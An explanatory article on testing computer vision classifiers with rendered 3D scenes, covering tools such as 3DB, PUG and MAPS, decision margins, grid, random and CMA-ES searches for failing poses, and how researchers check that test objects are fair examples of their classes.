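# Photorealistic simulation for testing computer vision models: finding failures and explaining decisions

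## What is a rendered test, and what can it show that photographs cannot?

A computer vision model takes an image and returns a prediction about it, such as the name of the main object. Most tests of these models use photographs. A rendered test uses computer graphics instead. The tester describes a three-dimensional scene (the object, its material, the lights, the background and the camera), a renderer computes a 2D image from that description, and the model makes a prediction about the image. Researchers run these tests to find the conditions under which a model fails and to work out which property of a scene its predictions depend on.

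For example, a tester might render a 3D coffee mug in a kitchen, which the model correctly labels "coffee mug". If the tester then replaces the kitchen with a street, keeping the mug, angle, camera and distance the same, the model might label it "bucket". Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) ran a large version of this test in *3DB*, with one mug in 408 environments.

The tester now knows that the swap caused the change of answer for this model and this pair of scenes, because nothing else in the scene differed and a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same image every time. Photographs seldom allow a causal finding like this, but the finding is narrow. The tester still doesn't know what about the street mattered, which could be the colours, the clutter or a lamp-post next to the handle. The model might answer correctly if the mug were turned by thirty degrees or replaced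 with a different one, and it might correctly classify a real mug on a real street.

Changing the background can also change the light on the object. Testers often make a background from an environment map, a panoramic image that wraps around the whole scene. In Blender, a free 3D program that many of these studies use, that image supplies both the backdrop and the illumination, according to Blender's *World Environment* page. Replacing the kitchen panorama with the street panorama therefore changes the highlights and shading on the mug too. Blender's *World Settings* page describes how to show the camera one image while lighting the object with another. A careful tester would then render all four combinations of kitchen or street backdrop with kitchen or street light, and see which swap flips the model's answer. If neither swap flips it alone but both together do, the cause is the combination.

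### Scores, scenes and renderers

The model in the mug test is an image classifier. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each of its classes and outputs the class with the highest score. Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, from teapots to dog breeds. The test object has to belong to one of the model's classes, because otherwise no output would be correct.

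Right or wrong is a coarse measure, so testers often look at the decision margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If θ stands for all the settings of the scene, z for the scores and c for the correct class, the margin is

m(θ) = z_c(θ) − max z_i(θ), taken over all classes i other than c.

A positive margin means a correct answer and a negative one means an error. Suppose the mug's margin is 0.2 in the kitchen and −0.1 in the street. The answer flipped, but the kitchen margin was so small that almost any disturbance might have flipped it. A fall from 6 to −4 would show a much larger effect. A fall from 6 to 0.5 would also show that the background had a clear effect, but it would not change the accuracy figure, because both answers are correct. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3D objects for tests of this kind,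 gives another reason to prefer the margin to the correct class's own score. Some scene changes raise or lower all the scores together without changing the model's decision.

The other part of the test is the scene. The object's shape is a mesh, a surface made of small connected polygons, usually triangles. Its material determines how the surface responds to light, including its colour, its roughness and whether it reflects light like metal or like clay. The camera has a position, a direction and a lens. Each adjustable property, such as camera distance, object rotation or light power, is a scene parameter, which a tester can set to an exact value and return to later.

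Renderers turn all this into pixels in two main ways. Rasterisation works out which surface each pixel shows, then uses shortcuts to estimate the light on that surface. It is fast and widely used in video games. Ray tracing follows rays of light through the scene. Path tracing, its most common form in realistic work, averages over many routes that light could take between the lamps and the camera, including bounces. This is slower than rasterisation but closer to the physics. Blender has a fast rasterising renderer, EEVEE, and a path tracer, Cycles. According to Blender's introduction to EEVEE, Cycles will always be the more physically accurate of the two. Since version 4.2, EEVEE has also traced rays, but only within the part of the scene that is on screen.

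The choice of renderer matters because rendering shortcuts show up in shadows, reflections and bounced light. If a model seems to fail on glare, it would be wise to render the scene again with a path tracer before concluding that the failure is real. Path tracing samples the routes of light at random, which adds grain, so two renderings of the same scene can differ slightly in their pixels. When the model's margin is small, the tester should check that the grain alone does not change its answer.

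Rendering speed limits how many scenes a test can cover. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) used the game engine Unreal Engine, which took about one second to render an image of 512 by 512 pixels. With 64 graphics processors in parallel, it rendered some 200,000 images in about an hour.

### Why photographs mix causes together

Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of mugs photographed on desks and 50% of mugs photographed on beaches. People photograph desk mugs from a chair, at arm's length, under a lamp. They photograph beach mugs from above and further away, in hard sunlight, and more of those mugs are enamel or plastic. Any of these differences, or the beach itself, could account for the gap. Collecting more photographs doesn't help much, because people take the new ones in the same way. A statistician can adjust for labelled differences, but people rarely label details such as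 the height of the sun.

Galella and colleagues point out that throughout ImageNet, an object's identity is correlated with background, viewpoint, lighting and scale. A model can learn these correlations as shortcuts that fail outside the dataset, yet still score well on similar photographs.

Some photographic test sets try to break the links. For ObjectNet, photographers deliberately varied the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. This removes much of the bias, but Galella and colleagues note that ObjectNet has only a few discrete conditions for each factor and no way to change one factor while keeping the others fixed. Bordes and colleagues make a similar criticism of NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by context, because each image has its own setting. When a model fails, the cause may be the setting or the particular animal.

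Their own answer was to render 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera orientations, for a total of 215,040 images. They argue that if a model recognises the elephant on a road but misses the same elephant in a museum, the background caused the failure. The argument is sound as long as "background" includes the lighting that comes with each scene.

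Photographers can keep nearly everything in a scene constant by using a studio with a turntable and fixed lamps. But the work is slow, and a studio can't easily reproduce a street at five in the afternoon.

### Editing the picture or changing the scene

An easier approach is to change one thing in a photograph with image-editing software. Researchers have pasted objects onto new backgrounds, laid patches over them, and used style transfer (a technique that repaints one image with the textures of another) to give a cat the skin of an elephant. Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge the care taken in this work but say the edits still tend to leave artefacts and can lack realism.

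A glazed mug cut out of a kitchen photograph and pasted into a snowfield still reflects the kitchen window, is lit from the wrong side, and has a faint rim of kitchen along its edge. If the model now fails, the cause may be the snow or the rim. Cutting and pasting also cannot turn the mug around, because the photograph has no information about its far side.

Changing the scene before rendering avoids most of this. The renderer recomputes the reflections, shading and outline for the new surroundings, and the tester can choose any viewpoint. The tester can also combine several changes, such as a rotation and a new background, and still separate them afterwards.

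Edits also have advantages. The pasted mug is a real mug, with real scratches, and its pixels are identical in both pictures, whereas the pixels of the rendered mug change with the light. Pasting may therefore be the better choice for testing how the model responds to the surrounding pixels alone. But testing what happens when a mug moves from a kitchen to a street requires rendering, because the light on the mug changes too.

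### Average case, worst case and the gap to reality

One pair of images doesn't support a general conclusion, so a tester specifies a range of scenes, for example every rotation of the mug, camera distances from half a metre to three metres, and fifty environment maps. Average-case robustness is how often the model fails over that range, measured as the share of scenes where the margin m(θ) is below zero. Worst-case robustness is whether any scene in the range fails, meaning the smallest value of m(θ) is below zero.

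A model can do well on average and badly in the worst case. If it fails on three of 10,000 scenes, its average failure rate is only 0.03%, but it still fails in the worst case. One failing scene is enough to establish a worst-case failure. If 3,000 randomly drawn scenes produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but there may still be a small set of scenes where the model always fails. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to cause an error, is about the worst case, while Leclerc and colleagues mostly study the average case.

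Both measures depend on the range the tester chose. If that range lets the camera back away to a hundred metres, every classifier fails in the worst case. Averages also depend on how the tester draws scenes from the range. Galella and colleagues spread their scenes over nine parameters, more broadly than any photographer or robot would, and they say their collection is for comparing models under the same conditions, not for measuring robustness in deployment.

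The remaining problem is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a model's behaviour on rendered images and its behaviour on photographs of the same situation. For example, Blender treats an environment map as infinitely far away and uses it only as a source of light, so the mug casts no shadow on the pavement behind it and seems to float unless the tester adds a floor. This may not affect a classifier. Comparing two renderings also gives some protection, because the mug floats in both, so floating alone can't explain why the answer changed. But floating could matter on a bright pavement and not on a dark worktop, and the tester would then blame the street for a fault of the simulation, an error that only photographs can rule out.

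### Where the method came from

Kaneva, Torralba and Freeman (2011) faced these problems in *Evaluation of Image Features Using a Photorealistic Virtual World*, before today's classifiers existed. Other groups had already used synthetic images to evaluate surveillance systems and train pedestrian detectors. Kaneva's group wanted to compare feature descriptors, short lists of numbers that summarise the patch around a point in an image so that a program can find the same point in another image. They could not separate causes with the available photographs. Pictures of famous landmarks mixed differences in viewpoint, light and camera type, and a studio set of 100 objects from 144 viewpoints had only three lighting conditions and no complex scenes. So they rendered a virtual city of 12 blocks and 82 different buildings from 200 camera positions, in three directions and at five times of an August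 day. This gave them 3,000 images, and they knew exactly which pixel in one matched which pixel in another.

They also checked the simulation against photographs by rendering the Statue of Liberty and comparing four descriptors on the renderings and on an existing set of photographs. They scored each descriptor by the area under a curve that plots correct matches against false ones, where 1 is perfect.

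| Descriptor | Statue of Liberty, photographs | Statue of Liberty, rendered | Notre Dame, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG8 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| SIFT16 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| GLOH8 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| DAISY16 | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.964 |

The ranking is the same in every column, which Kaneva and colleagues take as a sign that relative results carry over from the virtual world to the real one. The evidence is encouraging but modest, because they compared only four descriptors, three of them nearly tied, and a ranking that stays the same from one monument to another is probably not hard for a renderer to reproduce. The benefit of controlling the scene is clearer. GLOH8 did about as well as DAISY8 and better than SIFT8 when only the sun moved, but fell to the level of SIFT8 when only the camera moved. Their explanation is that the layout of the regions over which a descriptor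 pools its measurements matters when the light changes, while the number of regions matters when the viewpoint changes. Photographs that varied both light and viewpoint at once would have mixed the two effects.

Two things then made such tests much easier to build. First, game engines became good enough to use without modification. CARLA, a driving simulator from 2017, runs on one, and Bordes and colleagues could buy objects that artists had made for games. Second, large collections of 3D objects became available, from ShapeNet in 2015 to Objaverse-XL in 2023, which has more than ten million. Few of these objects came sorted into ImageNet's classes, so people still had to choose and check them. A well-known 2019 study of object poses used 30 objects. Bordes and colleagues had 724, in 151 ImageNet classes, and Galella and colleagues have 2,618, in 560 classes. Coverage depends on what 3D artists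 like to make. The newest set includes at least 80% of ImageNet's classes of furniture, vehicles and musical instruments, but only about 13% of its mammal classes and 5 of its 118 dog breeds.

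## How is a 3D scene turned into a test of a vision model?

The test of one mug in 408 environments ran on 3DB, a software library that Leclerc and colleagues built at MIT and Microsoft Research. They released it in 2021 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Earlier researchers usually wrote a separate tool for each kind of change, such as rotating an object or swapping its background. 3DB handles all these changes in one program, and a tester can replace any part of it, including the renderer, without rewriting the rest.

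### A test in 3DB, step by step

The tester starts by collecting meshes of objects the model should be able to name, and surroundings to place them in. The surroundings are usually environment maps, though 3DB also accepts a fully modelled room. Leclerc and colleagues gathered 19 meshes in 16 ImageNet classes. Some came from YCB, a set of everyday objects for research on robot hands, and they made the rest by scanning objects bought on Amazon. Scanning can't measure how metallic or reflective a surface is, and it tends to record reflections on shiny objects as part of their colour, so a lamp in the scanning room can end up as a white patch on a hammer. The team therefore adjusted the roughness and reflectance of the scanned objects by hand.

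Next, the tester decides what may change. In 3DB each kind of change is a "control", a piece of code with one or more scene parameters. The library includes more than ten. Some change the scene before rendering: they rotate the object, move the camera, change the lights, put something in front of the object or give it a new surface. Others change the finished image, for example by adding blur or noise. The difference matters for effects that depend on distance from the camera. A simple fog filter on the finished image hazes the mug as much as the hills behind it, whereas fog inside the scene would be thicker over the hills.

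A tester who needs some other change writes a function that takes the current scene and some parameter values and returns the changed scene. Leclerc and colleagues wrote one that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. One of the researchers went from the idea to the finished results in less than a day.

The controls and their permitted values form the search space. Suppose a tester has one mug, 50 environment maps, 12 rotations and 5 camera distances. These give 50 × 12 × 5 = 3,000 scenes, and applying three strengths of blur to each would produce 9,000 images. The tester then picks a search policy. 3DB includes a grid search, which renders every combination of the chosen values, and a random search, which draws values from the permitted ranges. A grid search is fine for a few thousand scenes. Larger spaces may need a policy that uses earlier results to choose the next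 scene, which the tester can write and add to 3DB.

The vision model needs little preparation. 3DB accepts any image classifier written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and also object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find. For other tasks, the tester writes an "evaluator", code that compares the model's output with the correct answer. The correct answer is easy to get in a simulation because 3DB can produce, along with each image, a map of which pixels belong to the object and a map of how far away everything is. For a photograph, someone would have to draw the outline by hand and measure the distances.

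Finally, 3DB writes the results to log files and displays them in a browser dashboard. One panel shows the scenes and changes that caused failures, another shows the results for a single object, and a third shows averages over all objects and environments. The tester can also choose two controls as the axes of a heat map, then either fix each remaining control with a slider or average over all its values.

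Averaging can hide a failure. Leclerc and colleagues' classifier was generally very good at recognising an orange at double zoom but failed at that zoom in one sunlit mountain scene, which a chart of zoom alone would not have shown. The logs can also link each pixel to the point on the mesh that it shows, so a tester can colour the mug's surface by how often the model was right when each part was visible.

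### Spreading the work over many machines

Rendering is the slowest step. In Leclerc and colleagues' main experiments, each image of a scene with a complex background took about 15 seconds. At that speed, one machine rendering one image at a time would need about 12.5 hours for the 3,000 mug scenes.

3DB therefore divides the job between a central program, the orchestrator, and workers, which are copies of a second program running on other processors or machines. The orchestrator builds the search space from the controls, runs the search policy and sends the chosen scenes to the workers. Each worker renders its scene, runs the vision model on the image, and sends the image and the prediction back to the orchestrator, which saves them.

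With this arrangement they rendered about 100 images per second, which would finish the mug scenes in half a minute. But each image takes 15 seconds, so that rate requires rendering about 1,500 images at once, and few testers have the hardware for that.

Leclerc and colleagues also measured the orchestrator's own speed by running it with dummy workers that rendered nothing. It handled 415 scenes per second on average and 800 at its peak, so coordinating the work was not what limited the real experiments to 100. The orchestrator runs a separate copy of the search policy for each pair of object and environment, and the number of copies running at once limits how many workers it can keep busy. A test of one mug in one room would therefore probably gain little from a thousand machines. Each copy also takes up memory, so they capped the number running at once.

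A tester without a computing cluster can give up some realism for speed. Leclerc and colleagues suggest replacing Blender with a rasterising engine such as Panda3D when speed matters most, or with Mitsuba, a research renderer, when physical accuracy matters most.

### Rendering in advance or on request

Bordes and colleagues rendered the *PUG* images once and published them as datasets, so most users never need to run a renderer. They bought 3D objects and backgrounds from Epic Games, the company that makes Unreal Engine, and took others from Sketchfab, a website where artists share 3D models. They assembled these in Unreal's editor and compiled them into a stand-alone program that runs on a computing cluster and accepts instructions over a network. A researcher uses a Python library to send the program a list of settings, for example for a large elephant with a grass texture in a museum.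 The program arranges the scene, freezes it and returns an image.

PUG: Animals, a set of 215,040 animal images, contains every combination of its settings. Generating the images took about an hour on 64 graphics processors and would have taken two and a half days on one. Because the set is complete, for every picture of the elephant there are 63 others that differ from it only in the background. A tester can also look for combinations of settings that cause errors, such as a texture that causes them only when the animal is small. A researcher can train a model on images with some of the backgrounds, then test it on images with the rest.

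But complete sets grow quickly as properties are added. PUG: ImageNet has 724 objects, 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and 7 light intensities. Rendering every combination would produce about 6.6 billion images and take the same 64 processors more than three years. Bordes and colleagues instead varied one property at a time, which took only 88,328 images, or 122 per object. The set therefore tests almost no combinations of changes. It would not reveal, for example, that a model misses a teapot only when it is both small and dimly lit.

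Galella and colleagues published the objects and rendering code for MAPS, so users decide which images to make. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the team searched Sketchfab by hand and noted up to eight realistic candidates. They kept only models that anyone may reuse and redistribute, and left out cartoon-like and AI-generated ones. They then inspected every file, removed display stands and other scenery, and split a scene with several chairs into separate chairs.

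Artists build their models at different sizes and in different positions, so the same camera distance would mean something different for each one. Galella and colleagues therefore moved every object so that its centre sits at the same point. They defined the centre as

c = Σ A_f c_f / Σ A_f,

where A_f is the area of face f of the mesh, c_f is the middle of that face, and the sums run over all faces. Weighting by area stops a part with thousands of tiny polygons, such as the spokes of a wheel, from pulling the centre towards itself. They then multiplied the object's size by

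s = 0.5 / max ‖v − c‖,

where v runs over all the corner points of the mesh, so that the furthest point is exactly 0.5 from the centre. A program also worked out which way was up, on the assumption that the heavier end belongs at the bottom, and a person corrected its mistakes.

Scaling every object to fit the same sphere makes a strawberry as big as a bus. A camera distance of 8 therefore means sixteen times the object's radius, not eight metres, and a tester has to convert it before drawing conclusions about real distances. A long, thin object such as a train also covers far fewer pixels than a football scaled to fit the same sphere.

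MAPS lets the user set nine parameters: the camera's distance, its roll and its two angles around the object, the power and two angles of a single lamp, and the hue and saturation of the background. Each can take any value in its range. If the model fails on a mug at 40 degrees, the user can try 39 and 41, which a fixed set of images seldom allows. MAPS can't repeat the test with the kitchen and the street, because its backgrounds are plain colours. It also doesn't yet offer floors, neighbouring objects, objects in front of the target or texture changes.

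The same project can offer both fixed images and on-demand rendering. *PUG*'s compiled program can render new scenes on request, even while a model is training, although Galella and colleagues list PUG: ImageNet as a set without on-demand rendering. The licence may be the bigger obstacle, since anyone who uses Unreal and the objects from its store has to accept Epic's terms, while Blender is free and open. A clear advantage of fixed images is that two laboratories that download the same set test their models on identical pixels, whichever version of the renderer they have.

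### Checking the objects before counting failures

An error is informative about the model only if the object is a fair example of its class. If an artist has made a mug that looks like a bucket, the answer "bucket" is little evidence of a flaw in the model. Researchers have checked in several ways whether objects are fair examples.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested classifiers on familiar objects in unusual positions, so they first had to show that the classifiers could recognise the same objects in usual positions. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept 30, mostly vehicles and street objects. They rendered 36 ordinary views of each on a white background, turning the object in steps of 30 degrees at each of three distances. Inception-v3, a classifier from Google, correctly classified 83.23% of these images, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

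That comparison favours the renderings. The 77.45% covers all 1,000 classes in photographs with real clutter, while the 83.23% covers only 30 classes, rendered with nothing behind the objects. Alcorn and colleagues also chose the 30 objects partly because Inception-v3 recognised them with high confidence. This suited their purpose, because if the classifier fails on an upside-down bus, they know it can recognise the same bus the right way up. But the higher figure doesn't show that the renderings resemble photographs.

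They separately examined how closely renderings resemble photographs, using 116 pairs of images. To make each pair, they took a photograph from the internet, erased the object with Photoshop, and rendered a similar 3D object in the same place and pose. They report that most of the renderings could pass for photographs when seen alone, though they give no score for this. They also ran Inception-v3 on 56 of the pairs, and its top label was the same for the photograph and the rendering in 40 of them (71.43%).

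It is hard to tell whether 40 out of 56 is good, because Alcorn and colleagues give no baseline for pairs of real photographs. Even two photographs of the same car from slightly different angles might not always get the same label. The 56 pairs also show 17 objects that were not among the 30 in the main tests. Alcorn and colleagues added these objects because they could find photographs of the exact same products, and they used a different renderer for these pairs than for most of the study's results.

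Leclerc and colleagues checked their objects one class at a time. They rendered each in an easy pose on a white background and compared the accuracy of ResNet-18, the classifier in all their experiments, with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class. These are the figures for eight of the 16 classes:

| Object | Accuracy on renderings (%) | Accuracy on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
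| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |

They write that the model classifies the objects correctly "at a reasonable rate". This is fair for six of these eight objects but not for the bowl or the mug, and some of their most detailed experiments use the mug. The figures are the same in the 2021 and NeurIPS versions.

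The low score could come from the mug's shape, material or pose, or from the white background. The labels could also lower it, because ImageNet has separate classes for "coffee mug" and "cup", and a model that answers "cup" gets no credit.

A tester can still learn something from a mug like this. If the model recognises it in 10% of the scenes with one background and 40% of those with another, the background affected recognition. But if the tester reports that the model misses mugs in 90% of street scenes, much of that 90% may be due to this particular mug. To address this, the tester can count only the scenes that the model got right before the change, as Leclerc and colleagues did when they tested new surface textures. The tester can also use several mugs. MAPS has a median of four objects per class, while 3DB's experiments mostly had one.

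Galella and colleagues applied a less strict test to their 2,618 objects, requiring a model to recognise each one in at least one scene. A search algorithm called CMA-ES adjusted the nine parameters to raise the probability of the correct class, rendering up to 6,000 images per object for each model. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, recognised 2,581 of the objects at least once. ResNet-50 recognised 2,604, and ViT-B/16, a more recent design, recognised 2,605. Five objects were not recognised by any of the three. Most were long objects, such as a bullet train and a chain, that covered very few pixels, and ViT-B/16 recognised all five once the camera could move closer.

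If a model recognises an object from one view, that is only weak evidence that the object looks right. When Alcorn and colleagues put 30 objects in random poses, Inception-v3 gave them 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels in total. A badly made mug might therefore get the label "coffee mug" by luck, especially when an algorithm is searching for a view that gets that label. But most of the searches were short, with a median of seven rounds of six images for ViT-B/16, and a lucky label would probably take longer to find. Better evidence is that people looked at every object and judged it to be a good example of its class.

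### Can people recognise the failing images?

These checks mostly cover images the model should get right. They don't establish whether anyone could name the object in the images it gets wrong. A school bus seen from directly below, at close range, may be little more than a dark rectangle with some pipes. If a tester counts such images as errors, the failure rate includes images with too little information for anyone to identify the object.

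Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the images their classifier got wrong, but we can't tell how many from the examples they show. They also concede that assigning an object in an arbitrary pose to a class is an "ill-posed task". The same problem applies to MAPS, whose camera can look from straight above or below and at any roll.

A tester could measure, without much expense, how often people recognize the objects that a model gets wrong. The tester would mix a few hundred failing images with images that the model got right, and ask several people to pick the object in each from a short list that includes the model's wrong answer. Suppose the model fails on half of all scenes, and people can identify the object in 60% of those failures. Then in 30% of all scenes the model fails where a person would have succeeded, and the failures in the other 20% reflect the tester's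 choice of scenes more than the model's ability.

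## How are failing scenes found among so many possible ones?

The MAPS renderer has nine scene parameters. Testing every combination of ten values for each would require a billion images of a single object, which would take about 32 years to render at one image per second, or almost four months at the 100 images per second that Leclerc and colleagues reached. Even this search could miss failures, because ten rotations around a circle are 36 degrees apart, and some classifiers change their prediction when an object turns by less than ten degrees.

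Testers render only a small part of the search space, and the search policy determines which part. The right policy depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate how often a model fails, the tester has to choose scenes independently of the model's outputs, because a search that steers towards failures will find them at a much higher rate than they occur in the whole space. To find out whether the model fails anywhere, it makes sense to use each output to choose the next scene.

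### Picking the scenes in advance

A grid search is the easiest policy to interpret, since every image has neighbours that differ from it in only one property. But it never tests anything between its grid points, and many of its images can be near-repeats. For example, if the lamp's direction, which takes up two of the nine parameters, doesn't affect the model's output, 99 out of every 100 images in the billion-image grid are redundant.

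A random search draws a new value for every parameter each time, so 1,000 images test 1,000 camera distances instead of ten. The share of failures among them also estimates the failure rate of the whole space. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of images, not the number of parameters, so 1,000 images give a margin of error of at most about three percentage points even with fifty parameters. But a random search is likely to miss rare failures. If one scene in 100,000 fails, 5,000 random images have only about a 5% chance of including a failure.

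Random draws can also bunch together by chance and leave part of a range almost untested. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this for each parameter individually. To choose 5,000 scenes, a program cuts each parameter's range into 5,000 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles each parameter's list of values separately and builds the first scene from the first distance, camera angle, lamp power and so on, the second scene from the second values, and continues down the lists. Galella and colleagues rendered 5,000 images of each object this way to measure how strongly classifiers depend on each parameter. They chose the method because it covers the space broadly with far fewer images than a grid would need.

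The even coverage does not extend to combinations. Dividing each of the nine ranges into thirds gives 19,683 combinations, each a mix of settings such as a distant camera, a view from below and a weak lamp. Five thousand images leave at least 74% of them empty. A failure that needs one particular combination of all nine can easily go unnoticed.

### Searching the poses of 30 objects

Alcorn and colleagues compared random search with two methods that use the classifier's scores to choose the next scene. They kept the object's surface and the plain grey background fixed and changed only the pose. A pose is six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). If w stands for these six numbers, R(w) for the rendered image and f_t for the probability that the classifier gives to some wrong class t, the search tries to find

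w* = arg max f_t(R(w)),

the pose in which the classifier is most confident of that particular mistake.

They began with random search. For each of the 30 objects, they rendered a million random poses under each of three strengths of light. Each rotation angle could take any value in a full circle, and the distance could vary widely, provided the object's centre stayed in the frame. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in 3.09% of poses, with results ranging from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella.

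Better lighting did little to reduce the classifier's 97% error rate. For a typical object, accuracy in the best and worst light differed by 2.29 percentage points, although that is a large difference relative to an accuracy of 3%. Shape had a clearer effect. A repeat of the search with three footballs, which look much the same from every side, gave error rates of only 4% to 5%. The footballs covered the same range of distances as the buses and jeeps, so rotation probably caused many of the errors on the other objects.

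With error rates this high, almost any random pose produces a failure. Finding a pose that causes a specific mistake, such as labelling a school bus a snowplough, is harder. Alcorn and colleagues tried to do this for the 50 most common wrong labels of each object. They started every search from the best of 300 random poses and ran it for 100 steps.

One of their methods follows the slope of a loss, a number that falls as the probability of the target label rises. Their fast renderer can't compute slopes, so they estimated them by finite differences. This means nudging one number up a little and then down a little, and comparing the two losses:

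∂L/∂w_i ≈ [L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2)] / h,

where L is the loss, w_i is one of the numbers that describe the pose, and h is the size of the nudge, here 0.001. They then moved every number a short way downhill and repeated the process. They replaced each rotation angle with its cosine and sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbours, which turned six numbers into nine. Each number needs two renderings, so one step costs 18 renderings and 100 steps cost 1,800.

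This method suits a renderer without grain because dividing by 0.001 multiplies any random error in the loss by a thousand. If a path tracer's grain changed the loss even slightly between the two renderings, the estimated slope could be mostly noise.

The other method used a differentiable renderer, which computes the slope for every number in one pass. An ordinary rasteriser assigns each pixel to a single triangle, so a tiny movement of the object either leaves a pixel unchanged or switches it abruptly, and neither gives a useful slope. The differentiable renderer makes this switch gradual, so slopes can be computed. However, the slopes are approximate, and the images were of lower quality.

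For a typical pair of object and target label, random search produced the chosen mistake in 78% of trials, finite differences in 92%, and the differentiable renderer in 32%. Alcorn and colleagues found the differentiable renderer's slopes surprisingly noisy, and combining views from six cameras made the search worse on the two objects they tried. They warn that the 32% isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the two renderers differed slightly in lighting and in how they divided the objects' surfaces into triangles.

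The comparison between 78% and 92% also needs care because all the methods ran for 100 steps, but a step of random search takes one rendering and a step of finite differences takes 18. Random search might have closed much of the gap with 1,800 renderings, but the paper doesn't report that result. The ordinary renderer was also several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one, so even 18 ordinary renderings took far less time than a single differentiable one.

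### Small turns, other models and retraining

Alcorn and colleagues measured how far an object has to move or turn before a correct answer becomes wrong. They took 100 correctly classified poses of each object, changed one of the six numbers describing the pose to 100 random values while keeping the others fixed, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The typical smallest change was 8.02 degrees for pitch, 9.17 degrees for roll and 10.31 degrees for yaw. Moving the object two pixels sideways, or changing the area it filled by 5.4%, could also cause an error.

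The starting poses behind these numbers came from the random search, so many were probably odd poses that the classifier only just got right. Turning a bus by eight degrees from an ordinary street view may be much less likely to cause an error. The numbers are also medians, so in half the cases the smallest change that caused an error was larger.

Next, they tested whether other models fail on the same images. For each object, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and gave them to two other ImageNet classifiers. For the median object, AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. AlexNet's result is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because it also got 99.67% of randomly chosen poses wrong.

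Better evidence comes from YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs. On 13 of the objects, it was right in 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but in only 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. In 27.7% of its mistakes, ResNet-50 also gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3, which is more often than chance would explain with nearly a thousand possible wrong labels.

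Training on the failures a search finds can greatly reduce errors on the objects searched, but may help much less with other objects of the same class. Alcorn and colleagues added 1,300 misclassified images of each of 30 objects to the ImageNet photographs and trained a new AlexNet on the combined set. The error rate on random poses of those 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

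This experiment used only one object per class, and all the added images had the same grey background, which the network could have used as a clue. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that many more objects might help, but said that no large public collection good enough existed at the time. All the models in the study date from 2012 to 2018, so its percentages should not be applied to newer ones. However, Galella and colleagues found that camera distance and elevation were still among the main causes of failure in all 20 classifiers they tested.

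### Searching without slopes: CMA-ES

Many renderers don't provide slopes, and estimating them takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to noise. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Galella and colleagues used to check that models could recognise their objects, needs only a ranking of scenes from better to worse. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) explains the general algorithm. To find a scene where a classifier misses a mug, a tester could apply it as follows.

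1. Start from one scene and draw a small batch of others around it. Each new scene is x = m + σ·N(0, C), where m is the centre of the batch, σ is the step size, and N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. The matrix C sets how widely the draws spread in each direction and which parameters tend to change together.
2. Render every scene in the batch, run the classifier, and rank the scenes by decision margin, with the lowest first.
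3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better half of the batch, with the most weight on the scene with the lowest margin.
4. Reshape C to favour directions that lowered the margin. If the best scenes were the ones where the mug was both further away and turned to the left, the next batch will spread out along that diagonal.
5. Adjust the step size. If the last few moves of the centre went roughly the same way, take longer steps. If they cancelled each other out, take shorter ones.

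The tester repeats steps 1 to 5 until a margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

Hansen's default batch size is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ scenes, where n is the number of parameters and the brackets mean rounding down. Nine parameters give a batch of ten, compared with 18 renderings for one step of finite differences. (Galella and colleagues cite the same formula but give its result as six. If their software used the true default, they rendered up to 10,000 images per object for each model, not 6,000.)

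The algorithm uses only the ranking of the scenes, so the score can be a margin, a probability or the logarithm of a probability, as long as the scenes come out in the same order. But the score does have to distinguish between scenes. If the tester recorded only "right" or "wrong", the first ten scenes might all be right, and the program couldn't tell which direction was more promising. The decision margin avoids this problem because it can differ between scenes that the model gets right.

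CMA-ES can still get stuck on a scene where the margin is 0.5 and every small change raises it, while a failing scene lies elsewhere. Hansen recommends restarting the search with a larger batch each time. A search with larger batches is less likely to get stuck but takes longer to settle.

### Failures in scenes like the training images

Alcorn and colleagues offered two explanations for their results. People seldom photograph a bus from underneath, so the training photographs may have lacked such poses. Or the classifiers may be fragile even in poses like those they trained on. Researchers can't use ImageNet to decide between these explanations, because nobody knows exactly which viewpoints and lighting its photographs cover.

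Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* by rendering the training images too. They used 40 objects in each of 11 categories and made 1,000 images of each object. All the objects had the same plain material and the same background. The program chose the camera's position, direction, rotation and field of view at random from fixed ranges, and did the same for one to four coloured lights. Any scene within those ranges could therefore have appeared in training.

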